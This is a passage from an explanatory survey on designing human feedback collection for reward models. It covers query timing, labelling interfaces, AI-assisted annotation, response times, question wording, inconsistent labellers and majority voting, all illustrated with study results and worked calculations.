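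An agent that practises for hours can also wait until it stops improving before it requests help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. SPARQ requested help when the arm's performance worsened by more than a set amount or had not improved for a set number of steps, and it had to wait after each request before making another. A program acted as the helper and supplied the action to take.

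With SPARQ, which asks for help when progress stalls, the arm succeeded in every attempt at the end of training and used 13.2% of its allowance of requests. Asking at every step also led to success in every attempt but used 26.6% of the allowance, and without help the arm succeeded in 61% of attempts. Asking at random times worked as well as SPARQ and used 12.6%. The experiment shows that about half as much help as asking at every step was enough, but not that asking when progress stalled was better than asking at random times.

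The researchers explain that help was useful at almost any time because the task was easy. The arm needed only the cube's position on the table and received a steady signal of how close it was. They expect SPARQ to have a larger advantage on harder tasks, but they tested only this one. The benefit of asking less also depends on the size of the penalty for each request. The researchers subtracted a small penalty per request from the score, and after this deduction the arm that always asked had the highest score.

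Random questions can also be a strong alternative in language-model training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection of response pairs for labelling with a method that chooses them, under the same budget. It raises the possibility that choosing pairs adds little when a strong model's own responses already provide a rich set of relevant ones. Christiano and colleagues' method of choosing clips also sometimes did worse than random selection. A designer can check whether selection is worthwhile by using part of the labelling budget for random questions and comparing results after equal labelling time.

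## Can a better screen get more or better labels from the same minute?

Most of the experiments so far used plain screens, such as two clips and a few keys. Designers can redesign the screen with the aim of collecting more labels per minute or making each label more accurate. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) describes one recent design for each aim.

Getting more labels often conflicts with getting better ones, because people look less closely at each clip when they label twenty at once and finish fewer labels when they check every fact. But speed can make up for a lot of error. An answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, so a labeller with that accuracy who doubles their speed provides more information per minute as long as their accuracy stays above about 79%.

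### Labelling regions of a map

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, had people label groups of similar moments instead of single ones. Their screen shows 2,000 moments from the agent's attempts as dots on a map, where two dots tend to be close together if the moments look alike and the current reward model scores them similarly. The labeller hovers over a dot to see a picture of the moment, draws loops around groups that seem about equally good, and ranks the groups. The program then records every moment in a higher group as better than every moment in a lower one.

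Five groups of 20 moments make ten pairs of groups, each with 400 pairs of moments, so ranking the groups once produces 4,000 comparisons. These contain far less information than 4,000 separate answers. Five groups have 120 possible orders, so the order provides at most 6.9 bits. The rest of the information comes from which moments the labeller grouped together.

Even so, the method saved a lot of labelling time on two of three simulated tasks. A robot arm learned to reach a point after 22 minutes of labelling, while ordinary comparisons took 56 minutes to match that performance. A cheetah learned to stand on its head after 30 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours. On the third task, in which a swimmer had to curl up, both methods quickly reached the best possible behaviour.

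Most of these labels came from a program that imitated a person. Zhang and colleagues also had a real person label groups for the arm and the swimmer, which worked about as well as the simulation or better. They didn't do this for the cheetah, which showed the largest saving. They also assumed that each ordinary comparison took 3 seconds, a figure from Christiano and colleagues' video clips. People may compare two still pictures faster, which would reduce the advantage of grouping. But the simulated labeller that made the ordinary comparisons never erred, which favoured comparisons.

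The method only works when people can judge from a single picture. A picture can show whether a cheetah is upright, but not how fast a lander is falling.

### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to video. Its program sorts clips into a tree, with similar movements on the same branch, and draws the tree as a ring. Clicking on a branch opens all its clips. The labeller chooses two groups, removes or moves any clips that don't belong, and picks the better group. Lines across the ring show the comparisons the labeller has already made and those the program suggests based on disagreement between three reward models.

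Ten people with at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning used this screen and an ordinary pairwise screen for 21 minutes each. They taught a one-legged robot to hop to the right, following the same written criteria as Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

Participants produced 86.7% more preferences on average with the group screen than with the pairwise screen. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from the group screen were wrong, compared with 12.8% from the pairwise screen. Seven of the ten participants trained a better robot with the group screen. The average score was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with only ten participants, the researchers do not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

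The 86.7% figure overstates the gain in information because it counts pairs of clips, and one decision about two groups can produce several pairs. The error rate may be lower because people could choose which groups to compare, and groups that clearly differ are easier to judge.

The researchers' simulations also suggest that the choice of groups matters more than the number of labels. When each method was limited to the same number of preferences, agents trained on groups chosen by the program did worse than agents trained on ordinary pairs. Agents trained on groups chosen by a simulated explorer did slightly better than those trained on pairs, although the difference could be due to chance. The simulated explorer had access to the true reward of every clip and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best, which a real labeller could only approximate.

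### Would non-experts gain as much?

A better screen probably does not get more or better labels at first. The experienced participants rated the group screen as harder to use than the pairwise one. The participant who trained the study's best robot found the group screen more mentally demanding, and another said it took several rounds to get used to. Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that users should be focused and well trained. Each participant had 30 minutes to learn both screens, longer than they then spent working with either.

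If the group screen takes 15 minutes longer to learn and then produces preferences 86.7% faster, a labeller would need about 32 minutes in total, including the extra training, to catch up with someone who used the pairwise screen throughout. The group screen might therefore suit an employee who labels for weeks but not a crowd worker who stays for twenty minutes. The estimate also depends on non-experts eventually becoming as fast as the specialists, which the study didn't test.

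Choosing good comparisons may be harder for non-experts than operating the screen. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If labellers only report that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. They also need to report that crawling forward is better than lying still, even though neither is what they want. Someone who knows how reward models learn is more likely to think of including that second comparison.

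### When a group label is wrong for some members

Suppose a labeller prefers one group of five landings to another, but overlooks a crash in the preferred group that is worse than all five landings in the other. If the program pairs every landing in one group with every landing in the other, 5 of the 25 labels are wrong. If it pairs each landing only once, 1 of the 5 labels is wrong. The error rate is 20% either way, but in the first case five labels repeat the same mistake.

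Kompatscher and colleagues tried recording every pair, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and found that agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. So they recorded only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, with each clip appearing at least once.

Rankings cause a similar problem. According to Shi, labellers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information. The developers trained on all the pairs from each prompt together, because using them as separate evidence could make the reward model overfit.

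Errors in group labels also may not average out. Both programs group clips or moments by similarity, so a clip in the wrong group is often one that looks good but isn't, such as a smooth approach that ends just before a crash. Labellers will tend to make the same mistake about similar clips. Zhang and colleagues' map adds another risk because the reward model partly determines where each moment goes. If the model wrongly scores a bad moment highly, the map may place it among good ones, and a labeller who draws a loop around them all will confirm the model's mistake.

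Labellers can prevent this by checking every member of a group, but then they lose much of the time that grouping saves. As a compromise, they could check a few random members and split the group if any look out of place.

### Breaking long answers into claims

Two long answers from a language model are hard to compare because labellers have to remember the first while they read the second. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make this easier with a screen that uses a language model to split each answer into short claims. For example, it would split "Add water and mix until the dough is firm" into a claim about adding water and another about mixing. Claims that are less relevant to the user's question appear in lighter grey, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. The original answers stay on the screen.

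The researchers asked 160 crowd workers to judge which of two answers was more helpful, for five pairs with DxHF and five with a plain screen. With DxHF, 66.3% of choices matched the existing label in a public dataset, compared with 61.6% on the plain screen (p = 0.03). Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The gain in matching choices rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out choices that people had been completely certain about.

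If both answers are equally likely to be the better one, an ordinary judgement with 61.6% accuracy provides 0.039 bits of information, and a DxHF judgement with 66.3% accuracy provides 0.078 bits. One DxHF judgement therefore provides about as much information as two ordinary ones, so despite taking an extra 18 seconds, it saves time if an ordinary judgement takes more than about 18 seconds.

| Time per ordinary judgement | Ordinary judgements, bits per hour | DxHF, bits per hour |
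|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| 30 s | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 60 s | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The answers in the study had at least five sentences each, so reading a pair carefully probably took well over 18 seconds. DxHF therefore seems to be a better use of time than collecting more labels on the plain screen. It also seems better than having three people label the same pair on the plain screen. If their mistakes were independent, their majority choice would be right 67% of the time, only slightly more often than one person with DxHF.

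The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the accuracy gain, which the study didn't measure precisely. If DxHF's true gain were only 2 percentage points, the tool would be worth using only when an ordinary judgement took more than 47 seconds. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend learning to use the screen, and it treats the dataset's labels as correct, although they record other people's opinions.

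A follow-up with 36 people tested which features mattered. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the grey shading. Each person made only three judgements with each version, so the differences are one and four judgements out of 108, far too small to show which feature helped.

Some participants found the claims distracting when the question was simple, and several said they would use DxHF for complex questions and the plain screen for the rest. The tool has a button that shows or hides the claims, so a labeller could open them only when unsure. This might keep most of the gain in accuracy while adding less than 18 seconds per judgement. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone, style or coherence, which depend on reading the text as a whole.

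### Giving labellers search engines and AI tools

A clearer layout doesn't help a labeller who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much outside help improves labels. The same trained annotators labelled three similar sets of response pairs, with more help for each set. For the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also had notes written by language models, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good response should contain. For the third, they could also use search engines and AI assistants, and they had to search the web to check facts and have a language model run any code.

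The researchers added each set of labels to the same starting data, trained a reward model, and averaged its scores on several standard tests.

| Help given to annotators | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| With added notes | 72.1 |
| With notes, search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Search and AI tools produced the largest gain. The other gains are less certain, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided labels could be due to chance, and the further 0.7 from the notes only just exceeds that difference.

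The experiment doesn't show whether the tools are worth the time they take. Across the project, labeling each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, but the paper doesn't report separate times for the three conditions. Checking facts and running code presumably took longest. A designer would need to know how many more labels the annotators could have given in the same time without the tools. The team also had fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, so non-experts might use the tools less well.

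In another test, the researchers relabelled pairs that people had already checked, and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched 81% of the time, and people with AI help matched 87%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76% and 77%. It makes sense that tools help more with facts than with taste. However, the comparison favours AI help because the original annotators could also use AI tools. If a tool misled both them and the people relabelling with AI help in the same way, their shared mistake would count as agreement.

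### When labellers copy the tool

A label is supposed to add a person's judgement to what machines can already work out. If labellers just accept a tool's suggestions, the project is paying them for labels the tool could have produced alone.

Copying also removes the benefit of asking several people. Suppose five labellers are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority choice is right 90% of the time. If all five copy a tool that is right 80% of the time, each label is more accurate, but the majority choice is right only 80% of the time. Their perfect agreement would also make the labels look more reliable than they are.

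Liu and colleagues banned annotators from relying entirely on language models and held annotators responsible for the final choice. But to save time, they had language models check many objective responses in advance and mark them as correct or incorrect. Annotators generally still read each response, but they may have read less critically after seeing a verdict. The paper doesn't report how often annotators overruled the models.

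DxHF doesn't recommend an answer that labellers could copy, but it can still influence them by fading a claim that turns out to matter or by splitting a sentence badly. One participant warned that the tool's analysis could mislead people who didn't also read the whole text. For a similar reason, Kompatscher and colleagues hid the reward model's predictions from labellers and showed only where the three models disagreed.

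A designer can measure copying by showing labellers a wrong verdict from the tool on a few pairs with known answers and counting how often they accept it. The designer can also ask for a first choice before showing the tool's verdict, then let labellers change their minds. This takes slightly longer, but it records what they thought without help. The risk of copying is greatest when labellers can't check the tool's work themselves.

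### What a screen can record for free

A screen can also record response times. A quick answer suggests a strong preference, but it may also come from someone who answers everything quickly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each response time only with others from the same labeller. The method sorts a labeller's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences in reward for the faster ones. It uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause has little effect.

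Suppose a labeller makes two comparisons, one in 1.2 seconds and the other in 2.3 seconds. One candidate reward gives the faster comparison a difference of 1.7 and the slower one a difference of 0.5, and another candidate gives the reverse. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two candidates, because both make the labeller's two choices equally likely overall. ResponseRank uses the probability of the whole order:

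P(order) = exp(d₁) / [exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1] × exp(d₂) / [exp(d₂) + 1]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences in reward for the faster and slower comparisons, each positive if the model agrees with the labeller's choice. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison between equally good options, which always comes last. The first candidate gives the observed order a probability of 0.42 and the second gives it 0.17, so the learner favours the first. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

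With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as the standard method to reach the same performance. Real response times did not help in tests on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared language-model responses. ResponseRank grouped the answers by worker and by text length, since longer responses take longer to read, but response times still gave the reward model no useful information about the strength of a preference.

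A likely reason is that workers also had to say how strong their preference was, judge the responses on separate qualities and justify their choices. The recorded time covered all of these tasks, so a slow answer might have come from a long justification rather than a close decision.

Other signs of preference strength did better. MultiPref has four judgements for each pair, and using the level of agreement among them raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points. This signal requires no extra judgements only if a project already collects several per pair. Using workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score by just 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

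Response times might also help when labellers disagree. Suppose two people prefer response A by 1 point each, and a third prefers response B by 4 points. A wins the vote, but the average preference favours B. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference, even if each labeller is anonymous and answers only once. Their proof assumes that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. It also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If some people are more cautious and so answer more slowly, the method may underestimate how strong their preferences are.

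The researchers tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a similarity to the true average of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.994 from choices alone. The improvement was small, and two sums of money take only a moment to read. With long responses, differences in reading speed could hide the much smaller differences in time that come from the strength of a preference.

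Echenique and colleagues recommend recording response times because it costs almost nothing, and report that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include them. MultiPref is an exception, but its results suggest that total time on a page isn't enough. A screen should record when the labeller makes the choice, before any further questions appear. For video, it should also record when each clip ends, so the designer can separate watching from deciding.

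## Do the wording of the question and the training of labellers change the answers?

A labeller asked "Which clip do you prefer?" may take it to mean the clip in which better things happened or the clip in which the agent made better decisions. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that labellers tend to choose the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip.

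The main rival is regret, which measures how much the agent lost by not acting in the best possible way. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is:

Regret = best possible total from the start − (points earned in the clip + best possible total from the clip's end)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. If the vehicle starts five moves away and can collect each coin only once, the best possible total is 45.

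| Clip | Points earned | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three moves away from the destination, with a coin on each | 0 | 42 | 3 |
| B: three moves towards the destination, with no coins | −3 | 48 | 0 |

Partial return favours A by 3 points, and regret favours B by 3. With β = 1, a labeller who judges by partial return picks A 95% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks it 5% of the time.

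If labellers judge by regret but the learning algorithm is based on partial return, it will infer the wrong rewards from their choice of B. It may give coins a negative value, or give points for driving towards the destination in itself.

The two readings agree when both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. They also rarely differ in ordinary language-model training, where labellers judge a complete response. The difference matters more for short clips of a long task.

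### Three ways to steer the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer in the way a given formula assumes, rather than looking for the formula that best describes people. They first taught crowd workers how scoring works in the delivery game, so the researchers knew which clip each formula favoured. They then tried three ways to steer the answers.

One group of 39 people saw each clip's partial return, another group of 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told the first two to use the numbers.

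**Training.** Ten people learned to calculate a path's "score so far", or partial return. Another ten learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths from the same starting point in the same order as regret. Both groups practised on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on the last 12, and then judged 50 new pairs by the score they had learned. Ten controls answered "Which path do you prefer?"

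**Rewording the question.** Three groups of nine people had no training in either rule, and only the question differed:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended rule favoured. It includes a follow-up in which people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different points. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the steered answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's.

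| Method and intended rule | Control | Steered | Significant shift? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores, partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Displayed scores, regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training, partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training, regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training then new game, partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
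| Training then new game, regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
| New question, partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| New question, regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |

In every control group, regret matched more of the answers than partial return did. People apparently consider where a path is heading without being told to, so there is less room to shift their answers towards regret.

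Displaying scores had a large effect, but a designer can't use it because anyone who could calculate the scores would already have the reward function. Training and rewording don't require the reward function. Rewording is also free, while people who learned a rule took about twice as long to finish the study, or about 30 minutes instead of 15, going by the researchers' pay rate. The extra 15 minutes adds 18 seconds per answer for someone who gives 50 answers, but less than a second for someone who gives 1,000.

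Closer agreement with the formula did not always produce a better reward. People trained in partial return followed the rule well, yet the reward learned from their answers did worse than the one learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the same problem as with the hovering lander, which is that comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the reward's zero point. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a path that ended early and could help determine it.

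The significance tests also overstate the evidence because they treat hundreds of answers as independent, although these came from nine or ten people per group in the training and rewording experiments. One person who interprets a question unusually can affect up to 50 answers. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment for failing checks on whether they understood the game. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, and a project with the same standards could lose half its labellers.

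### Why didn't regret training carry over?

Designers who don't know a task's reward can't teach people to calculate scores in it, so the follow-up with the space game is the more realistic test of training. Training people to judge by partial return carried over to the new game, but training them to judge by regret did not.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant.

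The ratings of ability support the explanation better than the ratings of focus do. A score of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale, so people may have found the calculation hard without being especially tired. To calculate regret, they have to find the best route from the end of each path, while partial return only requires adding up points. Control participants in the space game already followed regret 73% of the time, about as often as people trained in regret did in the original game. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but have not tested this.

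The reward learned from the regret group's answers improved even though the answers matched regret no better than before. With ten people per group, this result may be due to chance.

### When a question is understood differently than intended

Another follow-up added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so a bad decision can turn out well. Regret then measures how good the decision to enter the tunnel was, regardless of the outcome. A third rule, the change in expected return, also includes luck. It adds the points earned to the best total the vehicle can expect from where it ended up, then subtracts the best total it could have expected at the start. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, scores well on this rule but badly on regret if the ticket was a poor bet.

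The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer ten people towards the change in expected return. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. People may have read "to start with" as asking them to choose before knowing how the tunnel would turn out. The researchers meant "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret, but it had no significant effect. They had chosen the questions by voting on their own suggestions, and these results suggest that designers should also test the wording on labellers.

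People may also disregard a score on the screen. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward appeared above it as a guide for close cases. When the clip with the higher reward looked clumsy or indirect, most of the volunteers preferred the other one, though the paper doesn't report how many such pairs there were.

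The numbers influenced the volunteers less than they influenced players of the delivery game, perhaps because the players had learned that the points were the goal, while the volunteers had a description of the task and could apply their own idea of a good movement. In close cases, though, labellers may copy a displayed score just as they may copy an AI tool's verdict.

### What does it mean when a labeller says nothing?

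Instructions also affect which behaviour people comment on. In TAMER, the program learned nothing when a trainer pressed no key. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, tested whether such silence could be useful. In the study, 26 volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and pressed neither about 30% of the time.

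The program treated each keypress as a judgement of the action with a 70% chance of being right. One approval raised the probability that an action was good from 50% to 70%, and a second raised it to 84%. These probabilities influenced which actions the agent tried while it learned from the game's own score.

Everyone first judged the recordings without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told half of them that silence would count as approval, and that they should press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other half that silence would count as disapproval and gave them the opposite advice about the keys. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same recordings, so the actions were the same but didn't look familiar. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games on two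 boards.

| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People taught the agent better than the simulated teacher did, which knew only one winning strategy and penalised all others. But on board 3, people's feedback lost most of its benefit when they were told that silence meant approval. They had been told to stay silent about reasonable moves and criticise any that fell short of the best, so they probably gave less approval to adequate moves.

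Agents also learned faster when the program counted silence as approval. This was true for feedback people gave before any instruction about silence, and even for feedback from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval.

That doesn't prove that people are silent when they approve. The recordings showed fairly sensible play, and a program that marked every recorded action as good did better than one that marked every action as bad. If the recordings had shown a beginner crashing into ghosts, counting silence as approval might have done harm. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the program could instead learn what each person's silence means.

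### Are the answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labellers have no settled preference to express, especially about values and harm. This challenges the assumption behind steering, that labellers have a preference and the question only affects how they express it.

They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Later studies found that answers change sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. People also choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to sort labellers' answers into four kinds:

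| Kind of answer | What happened | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeller formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The labeller misread or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen labellers |
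| Genuine preference | The labeller expressed a real value or taste | Use it for training |

To check whether an answer reflects a real preference, a designer can repeat the question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. Consistent answers suggest a real preference. However, these checks do not reveal when labellers consistently mean different things by the same word. For example, one person may always read "helpful" as informative, and another as emotionally supportive.

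The researchers applied the checks to two public datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations, and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful requests are. One PRISM labeller rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms labeller gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about maximising its power output.

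Of the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM that had exactly the same prompt and response, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures cover only answers that had failed a consistency check, so they don't show that more than half of all labels are non-attitudes. The researchers classified the pairs partly by their content, calling an answer a non-attitude if there was little to have a preference about. A shift in a labeller's private scale, as Yu and colleagues found with robot clips, could explain some of the smaller differences. The labeller who gave the reactor request a score of 0 may not have realised that it was dangerous.

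### Does removing inconsistent labellers help?

Inconsistent labellers can skew the average rating as well as add random noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labellers rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. For 18.6% of requests, filtering out highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers bias the results towards leniency. But the filter may instead favour harsh labellers. Someone who gives every request 100 out of 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. The 18.6% therefore measures how much the choice of labellers matters, but it isn't evidence that the new verdicts are more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such filtering produces better reward models.

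A designer could also keep the inconsistent answers and model them as noise. If someone chooses response A in 75% of contexts, that may be a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some constructed preferences, but argue that a noise model doesn't help when the labeller has no preference or when the answer depends on irrelevant wording. Repeating a small share of the questions would at least show how common the problem is in a given project. This check would have to happen during labelling, because labellers' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

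### When does steering put words in people's mouths?

If people form many of their answers on the spot, a vague question doesn't protect their true preferences. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", each labeller can interpret the question differently, and the designer can't see how. This is a good argument for steering labellers, since a precise question at least makes clear how the learner should interpret their answers.

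Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. Their experiments can't show whether this works, because the researchers gave participants the points to use. Participants did rate how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and the average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. People trained in partial return therefore followed a rule that they often thought picked the worse path.

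Wording and training can steer people's answers without making them inaccurate. Someone can truthfully report that path A has the higher score so far while thinking that path B is better overall. As long as the learner accounts for which question they answered, it can still infer what they value. Steering becomes a problem when the question or training also determines what counts as good. If a designer asks passengers which landing had less tilt instead of which was better flown, the designer has decided for them what good flying is. A designer can check for this problem by training one agent on steered answers and another on unsteered ones, then asking people who had no labeller training which agent they prefer. None of these experiments included this check.

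People often change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, according to studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024 and 2025) cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Sometimes they override their own judgement to teach the system norms they want it to have. For example, a passenger who enjoys steep, fast landings might mark them down because they think aircraft shouldn't learn to fly that way. The rating would misrepresent the passenger's taste but might accurately express how they think aircraft should fly.

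The answers a designer should want depend on why the designer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about other people's views, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Each role calls for different wording and a different response when labellers disagree with the designers.

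| Role | Suitable question | If labellers disagree with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers can overrule them |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Designers should weigh their knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Designers should preserve the range of views |
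| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Designers should normally accept the decision |

Telling labellers what to prefer is reasonable if their job is to extend the designers' judgement, as it was for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who were given written criteria for a good hop. If labellers are supposed to represent the public, telling them what to prefer defeats the purpose, and so does removing people for disagreeing with the designers. A consistency filter that mostly removed lenient labellers would leave the public's more lenient views underrepresented.

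Real projects often mix these roles. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labellers partly for agreeing with them. But some of their instructions just asked labellers to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeller could judge this by the company's standards, the public's or their own, and labellers who choose differently will disagree even if they have the same values.

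Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgement. Designers could set a chatbot's tone themselves, ask knowledgeable people about drug doses, and let a representative group decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. Coyne's argument is philosophical, and Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions change labellers' approach. Before collecting data, a designer can run a small test of several wordings on a task with known rewards and check which rule best predicts labellers' answers under each wording.

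## Is it better to pay for many non-experts, a few experts or an AI model?

If one labeller isn't reliable enough, researchers can ask several people to judge the same two landings and take the majority answer. If each person is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. All three are right in 34% of cases (0.7³), and exactly two are right in another 44% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A majority of five is right 84% of the time, and it takes nine people to reach 90%.

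Repeating questions is an expensive way to train a reward model, though. Three of these labels provide 0.36 bits if they cover three different pairs. If they all cover the same pair, they provide 0.31 bits, or 0.25 if the designer keeps only the majority answer. A reward model can average out mistakes across similar pairs, so not every label has to be right. Repeats are more useful for a test set, where each answer matters, and for finding out which labellers are reliable.

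### When labellers make the same mistakes

Suppose labellers are still right 70% of the time on average, but one pair in five is misleading because the worse landing looks smoother. Each labeller is right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the others.

| Labellers per pair | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one pair in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
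| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

Accuracy then stays close to 80% however many people the designer adds, because a larger group is more likely to be right about the ordinary pairs but also more likely to be wrong about the misleading ones. Someone who can see why the smoother landing is worse would help more than another ten people who can't.

### Finding reliable labellers without an answer key

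Majority voting also counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that estimate each labeller's reliability even when nobody knows the right answers. They work because reliable labellers agree with others more often.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and with Cleo equally often, but Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 52%. The designer sees only these agreement rates, but can work backwards from them. If two people with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make independent mistakes, their agreement rate a satisfies:

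2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

With three labellers, there are three such equations, and solving them recovers the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% also solve the equations, so the designer has to assume that most labellers do better than chance.

The best-known method for larger groups dates from 1979 and bears the names of its inventors, Dawid and Skene. It usually starts from the majority answers and then repeats two steps:

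1. Score each labeller against the current best guesses.
2. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labellers with better scores.

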